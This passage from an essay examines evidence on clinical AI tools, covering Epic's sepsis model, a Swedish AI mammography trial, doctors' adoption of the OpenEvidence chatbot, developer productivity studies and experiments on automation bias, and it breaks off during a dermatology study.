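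Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the researchers' configuration hypothetical. It said that their threshold suited a rapid response team casting a wide net, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also pointed out that the model would likely have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That last point is fair, and those patients are the 5 per 1,000 above. The point about the threshold is weaker. Michigan's own hospital used a threshold of 6 for its alerts, which was within the range Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have raised the share of missed cases above two thirds, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

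Epic also cited benefits to patients, including a 22% reduction in sepsis mortality at Prisma Health. That reduction is hard to interpret without a comparison to similar hospitals that did not use the model, because sepsis care was improving for other reasons too. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, provided better evidence. It ran a randomized test in its emergency department and reported earlier treatment with a sepsis warning system that alerted pharmacists as well as doctors. But the department had organized its work around the alerts, so a hospital that merely switched them on could not count on the same result.

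### Why the model looked better than it was

Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan study, attributed the gap between the study's 0.63 and Epic's figures to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and of little clinical use.

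Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, later showed how much it matters whether a model predicts sepsis before treatment begins. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders go into the patient's record, which the model uses as input, and the patient's score rises. An hour later the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, so a researcher counts the high score as a successful prediction, even though the doctor learned nothing from it.

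In 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations, the AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers used every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria, and to 0.47, no better than chance, when they also excluded scores from after the first sign that clinicians had acted. Some of the drop may come from records containing less data so early in a stay, but those early scores were the ones hospitals needed.

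Michigan's result was not unusual, although results varied between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and patients were sicker. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65.

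### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. Version 2 uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and a hospital can train it on its own patients. Hospitals were slow to switch. In May 2025, almost four years after the Michigan study, Epic counted 125 organizations using the old version and 78 using the new one, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

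The new version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The new version still performed well when they counted only scores from before clinicians had recognized the sepsis. False alarms remained a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. At Michigan this works out to roughly 190 alerts per 1,000 encounters, about as many as in 2021, though the alerts now caught 25 of 41 cases. The comparison is rough because the later study counted emergency visits and defined sepsis differently. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another,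 so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many more cases or get many more false alarms than it expected.

Dutta and colleagues tested the new version at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, before deciding whether to use it. They ran a silent trial, in which the model scored live patients but clinicians could not see the scores. Over 198,494 encounters, its AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. For the definition used to train the model, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers kept only the scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, which doctors often do when they suspect sepsis.

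The counting method also affects how accurate a model appears. Most studies take a patient's highest score, but staff on a ward receive alerts one at a time. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared both methods in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from the Tufts hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when they counted by patient and 0.62 when they counted by prediction, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from six to 24. They used the general version of the model without local training, which may have lowered both results.

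Tuttle and colleagues also examined the effect of muting further alerts for eight hours after each one. Wong's group had recommended this kind of muting to reduce the burden on staff, but in the Tufts data the eight-hour mute lowered the AUROC to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence a later correct alert. Neither group measured whether the alerts changed what happened to patients, even for the improved model.

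### A randomized trial in Sweden

Software has also done well in a large mammography trial. European guidelines call for two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, and researchers had long asked whether one radiologist with computer-aided detection software could replace the pair. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012) searched the literature for an answer and discarded 996 of the 1,049 abstracts found.

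The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was a similar test of a newer kind of software. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.0. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and, as CAD had done, highlighted suspicious findings. One radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a 10. Interim results showed 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected, with no rise in false positives, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

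Screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm, so detecting more is not necessarily better. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

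AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* overstates the main result. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that standard. Together with the higher sensitivity and reduced workload, this is strong evidence for using the software as the Swedish programme did. It is weaker evidence for American clinics, where a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram and the software can't save a second reading. The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

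### What carries over to language models

CAD and the sepsis model both spread on evidence that came from artificial conditions or from the developer, and financial incentives encouraged adoption before anyone independent had checked them. Checking the sepsis model was inexpensive. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) explains that Epic's software had already stored the scores, so the Michigan researchers only had to retrieve and analyse them. Any large hospital could have run the model silently for a few months first, as Mass General Brigham later did with version 2. If the tool is good, such a trial delays its benefit by months, whereas the independent evidence on CAD took nine years to arrive and did not remove it from practice, despite FDA approval having come first.

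These cases do not show that chatbots will disappoint in the same way. A doctor consults a chatbot when she wants help, so it doesn't overload her with alerts, and unlike a sepsis score, it cites papers she can read. Chatbots are also much more capable than CAD was in 1998, and the MASAI trial is a reason not to assume that a newer tool must repeat an older one's failure.

But it is much harder to find out whether a chatbot works. CAD and the sepsis model were each built to identify one condition, and doctors later learned whether the patient had it, so researchers could count the errors in hundreds of thousands of records. A language model produces prose in response to whatever a doctor types, and its error rate depends on the questions asked, as the two conflicting comparisons of OpenEvidence suggest. The patient's record may also not show that the doctor consulted it.

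Language models also change faster than trials can test them. The Swedish MASAI trial tested a single version of its software, and its final results came almost five years after the first woman enrolled. That delay was acceptable for a program that does one narrow job. A trial of OpenEvidence that began in January 2024 and took as long would not produce final results until late 2028.

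## Why do professionals come to depend on a tool before it is proven?

Medicare's extra payments helped spread computer-aided detection, and Epic rewarded hospitals for adopting predictive algorithms. OpenEvidence (2026), by contrast, says it has never paid a doctor to use its chatbot. Doctors adopted it because it is free, it answers within seconds and they rarely see an obvious reason to stop, but all of this can be true even if a tool is wrong more often than its users think.

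### Free access

Electronic health records spread slowly in the United States. Their adoption "only really occurred after government regulation", Anupam Jena told Harvard Medical School. A hospital has to buy and install a records system, but a doctor can use OpenEvidence just by downloading an app and showing that she is a doctor.

The app is free because advertisers pay for it. Many of them are drug companies, and their advertisements appear during the five seconds or so that the doctor waits for an answer, although the company says this happens on only 5% of questions. It expects to earn between $400 million and $500 million from advertisers this year, according to Avvenire. "We treated physicians like consumers," says its founder, Daniel Nadler, in the Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?*

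A hospital can ask for evidence before it buys software, but it has no such chance when doctors use a free app on their own phones. Executives at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, learned in a 2025 meeting with the leaders of OpenEvidence, one such app, that a third of their 9,000 doctors already used it regularly. Staff use of AI tools without their employer's knowledge or oversight is usually called shadow AI.

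Hospitals can also buy a tool through formal purchasing before it is proven, as they did with Epic's sepsis model. But those hospitals at least had stored scores they could check afterwards. A hospital whose doctors ask a chatbot on their own phones has no such record.

### Time pressure and the cost of checking

Kleiner Perkins (2025), an investor in OpenEvidence, attributes demand for the app to a coming shortage of more than 100,000 American doctors and a medical literature that doubles every five years. An investor's pitch is poor evidence for either figure, but doctors are under pressure for time. Nicholas Gavin, an emergency doctor at Mount Sinai, was working a night shift when a patient arrived with puzzling symptoms. Within seconds, the two medical students and the trainee doctor with him were consulting the app.

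In an earlier OpenEvidence announcement, Nadler says that doctors who ask a question want a "quick, accurate answer". They can tell at once whether an answer is quick, but often have to open the sources to judge its accuracy. Most of the doctors NBC interviewed do that only when an answer surprises them, according to Gizmodo.

A busy professional can reasonably rely on a tool's answers without checking each one. The average active user asks 39.5 questions a month, according to TechTarget. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes five minutes to open a cited paper and read the relevant part, that 3% of answers are wrong, and that reading the paper always exposes the error. Checking every answer would then take about 3.3 hours a month, or about 2.8 hours for each error found. If 6% of answers were wrong, it would take about 1.4 hours per error. As a tool becomes more accurate, an hour of checking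 finds fewer errors, but each error that remains can do as much harm as before.

### Citations read as proof

Ben Long, a doctor in Corinth, Mississippi, considers himself an AI sceptic. He said in the same newspaper report that OpenEvidence reassured him because it bases its answers only on high-quality, peer-reviewed work. He began by asking it factual questions and now treats it as "a consultant, a thought partner". But when a doctor discusses a difficult patient with the tool, the quality of its advice depends at least as much on how it applies its sources as on how good they are.

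References used to be a fair sign of care, because an author normally had to find a paper to cite it. A language model can add references to a bad summary as easily as to a good one. Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross warned in their editorial on the *JAMA* study that a citation does not amount to validation.

Courts have caught lawyers citing cases that an AI tool invented, and consultants have made the same mistake. In December 2024 the Australian government's employment department hired Deloitte to review a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The firm's report, dated 4 July 2025, contained three references to academic works that do not exist and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte admitted using AI, and the corrected version dropped more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits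 using AI in $440k report*). The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its A$439,000 fee (Storyboard18, 2025, *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*).

An invented reference is among the easiest errors to find, because a search for the title turns up nothing. Yet Deloitte's report was published with several. A welfare academic pointed them out, and the first press article appeared on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report, according to a letter from the Department of Finance. If Deloitte had misdescribed real papers instead, critics would have had to read those papers to notice. DEWR corrected the report again in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

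### What a doctor learns from her own experience

A doctor who has used a tool for months without trouble may feel that she has tested it. How much she has learned depends on how often the tool is wrong and how often she finds out. Nobody has measured either rate for OpenEvidence in daily use, so the figures here are again illustrative. Suppose that one wrong answer in ten ever comes to light. At 39.5 questions a month, a tool with a 3% error rate gives

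39.5 × 0.03 × 0.1 ≈ 0.12 known errors a month

which is one in about 8.4 months. The chance that she learns of none in three months, over 118.5 questions, is

(1 − 0.03 × 0.1)^118.5 ≈ 0.70

The table compares this with a tool that is wrong twice as often.

| | 3% of answers wrong | 6% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in three months | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Average time until the doctor learns of one | 8.4 months | 4.2 months |
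| Chance that she learns of none in three months | 70% | 49% |

After three months, nearly half the users of the worse tool could truthfully report that they knew of no errors. A doctor who began by thinking the two error rates equally likely should be only 59% confident in the lower one after three months without a known error. She would need about 19 months without one to reach odds of ten to one in favor of the lower rate, and by then the company may well have changed the model.

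A thousand average doctors who pooled their experience would do better. In one month they would learn of about 119 errors with the first tool and 237 with the second, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But somebody would have to collect the reports, and the count alone would not reveal the error rate. A tool with a 6% error rate whose users discover one error in twenty produces as many known errors as a tool with a 3% error rate whose users discover one in ten. People who have had no trouble also tend to check less, so a tool can seem to improve when it hasn't changed. To separate the error rate from the discovery rate, somebody has to check a random sample of answers, including those that raised no suspicion.

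Individual users never discover some errors, however long they wait. The London School of Economics' *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Gemma, a Google language model, played down women's physical and mental problems compared with men's when it summarized care notes. A social worker who reads a summary of one woman's needs sees nothing odd in it, because the pattern appears only when somebody compares many summaries.

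### Colleagues' use

Few doctors take up a tool based on their own experience alone. The physician Robert Wachter says he saw OpenEvidence spread among his colleagues within months. "I use it all the time," he told WYSU (2026). "We all do." All eight doctors and trainees interviewed by CNN said they regularly used medical chatbots. Reporters on such a story naturally look for users, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common the habit is, but they suggest that users have come to see it as normal.

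Evidence-based medicine arose in the late twentieth century to free clinical decisions from habit, senior doctors' prestige and word of mouth. The newspaper Avvenire sees a paradox in the fact that a tool meant to bring evidence to the bedside has itself spread by word of mouth or, in its words, "by contagion".

It usually makes sense to copy colleagues, since they may know something one doesn't, but their recommendations are separate pieces of evidence only if each of them tested the tool. If nine out of ten colleagues began using it because the tenth seemed happy with it, the group knows little more than he did, and he may have been among the 49%. Fewer than half the doctors in the American Medical Association's survey thought colleagues' use was important for adoption, but they may underestimate how much they learn from one another, or may think this happens without encouragement.

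### Employers who approve what their staff already use

In March 2026 Mount Sinai announced that it would put a link to OpenEvidence inside each patient's electronic record. Avvenire reports that NYU Langone also integrated the tool after its clinicians had begun using it on their own. An employer in this position has good reasons to approve the tool, because if it refuses, doctors may keep using it on their phones, and the employer will know even less about what they ask. Mount Sinai's agreement, however, gives the company no access to patients' data. Gavin, an emergency doctor and the system's chief clinical innovation officer, says that any closer integration would come only after rigorous testing.

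A new trainee who finds the link in the record has no way of knowing that the hospital added it because a third of its doctors were already using the tool. She may reasonably assume that somebody has checked the answers. Staff use leads to approval, which leads to more use, without anyone having measured how often the tool is wrong.

British social work has followed a similar pattern with AI scribes that draft case notes. Social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with the people they support, so a tool that cuts paperwork appeals to them. Last year, 85 local authorities used one such tool. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, spoke to social workers and to people who buy and evaluate the tools at 17 authorities. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), by the institute's associate director, reports that the social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic and that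 many said the software had given them more time for people.

The social workers also took full responsibility for the notes, and the time they spent checking them ranged from a few minutes to hours. They had caught gibberish around names and false reports that a client had thoughts of suicide. Nobody knows how many such errors they missed. A false report of suicidal thoughts can affect decisions about a family for years, or reach a court. The social worker may also face consequences, as BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* describes.

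Parker attributes much of the haste to a shortage of money. Local authorities have relied on light-touch pilots and sometimes on simplified purchasing procedures, and they have no detailed information on how the tools compare in accuracy or bias. Some staff use general-purpose products outside even these pilots. In a survey by the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School, people were quite happy with a digital scribe as long as a human checked its output. That condition is sensible, but nobody has established how much checking it requires. Parker accepts that the notes may still turn out to be as good as, or better than, those an overstretched social worker would write alone. That would prove the social workers' enthusiasm right, but the authorities had no good way of knowing this when they bought the software.

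### The argument from popularity

OpenEvidence thinks that wide use is the best evidence of a clinical tool's quality. "Revealed preference is the most demanding metric of a clinical tool," the company wrote in July 2026. (Revealed preference is an economist's term for what people's choices show they want.) The company argues that doctors train for more than a decade to apply evidence to real patients, and can judge "within a handful of queries" whether an AI tool is good enough. They can stop using a tool without penalty, and nobody makes them stay. "Physicians do not return to tools that fail them," it says, so it concludes that a tool hundreds of thousands of them consult every day must have earned its place by repeatedly giving accurate answers.

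NOHARM, a benchmark of harmful errors, included a randomized study of 101 board-certified physicians who worked through clinical cases. Physicians in the group that could use any resource turned to OpenEvidence in 22.3% of their responses and to all other external AI tools combined in 19.8%.

Doctors' free choice to keep using a tool is some evidence of its value, because they would soon abandon one that was useless or absurdly wrong. The 90% of users who come back each month are getting something they value, and a benchmark written by researchers may leave out what matters in patient care. Free choice is also better evidence than the adoption of computer-aided detection, where the insurer paid extra for each use.

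Asking a tool a few questions can reveal only whether it is very unreliable. If a doctor asks ten questions to which she knows the answers, she has an 11% chance of seeing no errors from a tool that is wrong 20% of the time. The chance is 54% if the tool is wrong 6% of the time, and 74% if it is wrong 3% of the time. She will probably catch the tool with the 20% error rate, but she can hardly tell the other two apart.

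Doctors naturally choose a tool that is fast, has a pleasant layout and gives a long list of references, because they can see these qualities. They can see accuracy much less often, so they inevitably give it less weight than they would want to. Mistakes also harm the patient more than the person who chose the tool. In the NOHARM figures, OpenEvidence was more popular than its competitors, but the physicians used no external AI in at least 57.9% of their responses. The company's announcement doesn't show whether those who chose OpenEvidence made better decisions as a result.

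In March, after a day with a million consultations, Nadler went further and said that they represented "one million moments where a patient received better, faster, and more informed care". The number of consultations cannot establish that, because it would be just as high if a tenth of the answers had been wrong and few of the doctors had found out.

### Testing the feeling that a tool helps

Professionals can't reliably tell whether a tool improves their work, which makes its popularity weaker evidence that it does. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly in software development, where researchers can time the work. The study, conducted for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers. They listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked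 on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or prohibit AI. The developers predicted that AI would shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The developers' forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they were not bad judges of time in general. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which none of them could observe because nobody did the same task with and without it. A doctor is in the same position because she treats each patient once and never sees what she would have decided without the tool.

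After the trial ended, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, the AI code editor it had provided. Becker and colleagues doubt that they did so only because they wrongly believed it made them faster. The work may also have been easier, and one developer said that it "felt like less effort". That is a real benefit, but it can also keep people using a tool that does not do what they believe it does.

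The developers spent some of their time checking the AI's work. Three quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Another developer then typically reviewed the finished work. A professional who skips such checks may save time, but she passes on the kinds of errors these developers caught.

The trial doesn't establish that AI slows programmers down in general. It was small, the developers knew their projects extremely well, and AI seemed to hinder them more on the tasks they knew best. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial at Google in which 96 engineers did the same assigned task. Those with AI finished about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error. The tools have also improved greatly since then. In a follow-up that began in August 2025,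 METR (2026) found that ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, for reasons discussed below that are also relevant to medicine. Developers who say that AI speeds them up may therefore be right now, but they said the same in early 2025, when measurements showed that it slowed them down.

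Self-reported gains from AI have stayed high. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of the work, the median fell to between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. People do some extra tasks only because AI makes them quick, so the gain in speed overstates the gain in value. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of the seven and was confident that both had exaggerated.

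These studies concern speed and value, but a doctor cares more about being right. A 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group also tested whether answers were correct. Dell'Acqua and colleagues let some of the consultants use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who had it worked faster and produced better answers. On another task, which the researchers had designed to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. A current model might well solve that task. But a consultant who had found GPT-4 helpful on the first 18 tasks would have had good reason to trust it on the next.

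Harvard Business School researchers studied 78 workers to see how AI affects people working outside their expertise, as doctors often do when they consult OpenEvidence, according to O'Reilly, a technology publisher. With AI, all the workers came up with ideas equally well, but those whose skills were furthest from the subject did 13% worse than the experts at carrying them out. Because the tool had closed the gap in planning, these workers could easily feel that it had closed the gap in execution too.

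### How dependence makes later trials harder

Developers' reluctance to work without AI undermined METR's follow-up study, and medical researchers should expect the same problem. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. Another completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. It concluded that its figures were unreliable and probably understated AI's real effect, because the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most were missing.

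A trial of a clinical chatbot would face the same selection problem. The doctors most willing to give up the tool for six months are probably those who use it least, so the trial would provide the least evidence about the doctors who depend on it. Doctors who believe the tool protects their patients may also feel it would be wrong to go without it, even if no one has shown that it does. Money could persuade some of them, but the payments may need to be large. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, although METR considers this evidence weak.

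Even a doctor who agrees to join a control group may go on using AI. In the NOHARM study, physicians with a free choice of resources used external AI in up to 42% of their responses. Researchers who compare a new tool with "usual resources" are therefore comparing it partly with itself or its competitors. Suppose that a tool reduces wrong decisions from 10% to 6% of the cases in which doctors use it. If one group always used it and the other never did, the trial would find a difference of four percentage points. If the first group uses it in 90% of cases and the second in 40%, the difference shrinks to two points:

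(0.9 − 0.4) × 4 = 2

The number of cases a trial needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference it is trying to detect. For example, if the difference is halved, the trial needs about four times as many cases. A trial of the original size could easily miss the difference and lead people to think the tool has no effect when it helps or harms.

Lost skills would also distort the result. Becker and colleagues suggest that developers who work with AI for long enough may become worse at working without it. The tool would then appear to help more over time, partly because the control group had become less skilled. One doctor in Missouri told NBC that he already saw students struggling to separate useful information from noise, and he feared that people quickly lose skills a tool takes over. This is one doctor's impression, but if he is right, a trial in 2030 would compare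 doctors who have the tool with doctors who have forgotten how to manage without it. The trial could no longer show whether patients are better off than they were before the tool arrived.

Selection and lost skills distort the result in opposite directions, and we have no reason to expect them to cancel out. Researchers can still make the cleanest comparisons where doctors don't yet depend on the tool, as at Cambridge Health Alliance, which blocks it. At a hospital that has already put a link to the tool in every patient's record, they would have to ask doctors to stop using it.

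## Do professionals notice when the tool is wrong?

Professionals who use an AI advisory tool keep the final decision partly because they are supposed to catch the tool's mistakes. To measure how many they catch, researchers have given doctors wrong advice on written cases, mammograms, tissue samples and examination questions. The doctors missed many of the errors in each setting, although most of the experiments made errors far more common than they should be in practice.

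### The Lahore trial

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each case came with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which the doctors could ignore, and they could also use conventional references. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. They meant the errors to be subtle but clinically significant, and thought a trained doctor should be able to spot them, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

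Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group a doctor belonged to. Under the plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or contradicted them, for the final diagnosis and for sensible next steps. In the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who received error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received the planted errors averaged 73.3%. Qazi and colleagues estimated that the errors lowered scores by 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). *NEJM AI* published the trial in 2026.

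The two averages differ by 11.6 points. The figure of 14.0 is larger because it comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other influences on the scores. With 22 doctors in each group, one group can easily have slightly better diagnosticians by chance. If the doctors who received the planted errors would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others on the same advice, their ability would hide part of the damage, and the true effect would be 11.6 + 2.4 = 14.0 points. For the final diagnosis alone, the adjustment raised the difference from 14.4 points to 18.3. The researchers had to choose how to adjust, and outsiders can't use the registry to check whether they chose in advance, because it does not make the analysis plan public. But the effect is large with or without the adjustment.

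Both figures probably understate how much an error hurts performance on the case that contains it. The registered plan suggests that they average over all six cases, three of which contained no planted error. If so, and if the errors did not affect performance on those three, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice the average, or 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the errors.

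The trial did not include a group that worked without AI, which makes the result harder to interpret. Doctors who received planted errors missed out on good advice as well as receiving bad advice. Suppose that a doctor would diagnose a case correctly 75% of the time alone, 90% of the time with correct advice and 70% of the time with wrong advice. The gap between correct and wrong advice is 20 points, but 15 of them are help she did not get. Only the remaining five are harm from the tool, and only these would show automation bias in the strict sense. Nor did the trial include untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the training helped. It does show that 20 hours of it left doctors open to being misled. (Other measures may do more, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of one with 72 AI-trained physicians.)

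### Earlier experiments with images

An earlier study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), did measure how accurate clinicians were without AI. In it, 457 American clinicians judged whether patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They were right 73.0% of the time on their own, and an ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also deliberately biased some models, for example to diagnose heart failure whenever a patient was obese. With advice from these models, the clinicians' accuracy was 11.3 points lower than without AI.

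Jabbour and colleagues also tested a popular remedy, adding explanations to the model's advice. Some clinicians saw the chest X-ray with the areas that had influenced the model highlighted, which should have revealed when a biased model had relied on something irrelevant. But clinicians given biased advice with these explanations still did 9.1 points worse than on their own, and the small improvement over biased advice without explanations could have been due to chance.

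The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar result from a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them much less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong advice more often.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured how much experience protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. They gave 27 radiologists a suggested category for each mammogram on the standard scale of suspicion. They said the suggestions came from an AI system, but they had chosen them themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

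| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Beginner and expert radiologists performed almost equally well when the tool's suggestions were correct. The experts did better only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then they rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. A hospital that judges its doctors by their results with a reliable tool may therefore learn little about who could catch the tool's errors.

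### Planted errors and real ones

Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases, and Dratsch and colleagues planted them in 30% of the cases after the first ten. No hospital would knowingly keep a tool that was wrong so often. Sánchez (2026) concludes in a review of the field, *Augmentation or erosion?*, that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or from designs with serious limits, and that it does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

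The average harm depends on how often the tool is wrong. If a wrong recommendation lowers a doctor's score on a case by 28 points, the average loss is 14 points when the tool is wrong in 50% of cases and 1.4 points when it is wrong in 5%. The 14-point loss in Lahore is therefore not an estimate of how ChatGPT-4o would affect a hospital's diagnoses. But this calculation assumes that doctors would catch the same share of errors when errors are rare, and they might catch a larger or smaller share.

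They might catch fewer because people who have checked fifty answers and found them all correct tend to stop checking. Deferring to the tool also becomes more sensible as errors become rarer. Let *d* be the chance that a doctor is right on her own and *e* the tool's error rate, and assume that their mistakes are independent. When the doctor and the tool disagree and one of them is right, the chance that it is the doctor is

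*d* × *e* ÷ (*d* × *e* + (1 − *d*) × (1 − *e*))

Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time. If the tool is wrong in half of all cases, as in Lahore, she is right in 80% of their disagreements and should keep her own answer. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, she is right in only 17% of their disagreements. A doctor who knew these odds and had no other way of deciding would accept the tool's answer every time. She would make fewer mistakes than she did alone, but would catch none of the tool's errors. Telling her to be more sceptical would help only if she could tell which disagreements she was right about.

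On the other hand, a rare error may be easier to notice. A strange recommendation stands out after weeks of sensible ones, whereas a doctor in Lahore who saw three strange ones in six cases may have decided that the tool's recommendations were normally like that. A doctor who is seldom surprised also has more time to look into each surprise. And the planted errors were subtle, while some of a real tool's errors may be crude enough for any doctor to reject. To find out which effects are stronger, researchers would have to vary the error rate between groups and give doctors more than six cases, so that they could get used to it. The doctors in Lahore had no time to learn how unreliable their tool was, so they probably relied on habits they had formed with a better one. If so, the share of errors they accepted may be closer to the share doctors accept in practice than the study's high error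 rate would suggest.

Written cases also carry no consequences. A doctor might read a recommendation more carefully if a real patient could die, and in practice she can examine the patient again, wait for a test result or hear from a pharmacist who questions the order. But the doctors in Lahore knew that somebody would score their work, and they had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case, which is more than many doctors have with a patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a more realistic randomized study in which physicians received AI suggestions while they were still questioning the patient, also reports signs of over-reliance. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes two experiments in which doctors trusted an AI's classification of patients over their own evidence, and in one of them the treatment had no effect.

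### When to follow the tool and when to resist

Researchers can study whether professionals notice a tool's errors without planting any, if the tool makes enough of its own. In August 2026, Chanda, Wies and colleagues did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using CORA, a retrieval-augmented tool they had built for dermatology. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, and then kept or changed their own. Their accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse.

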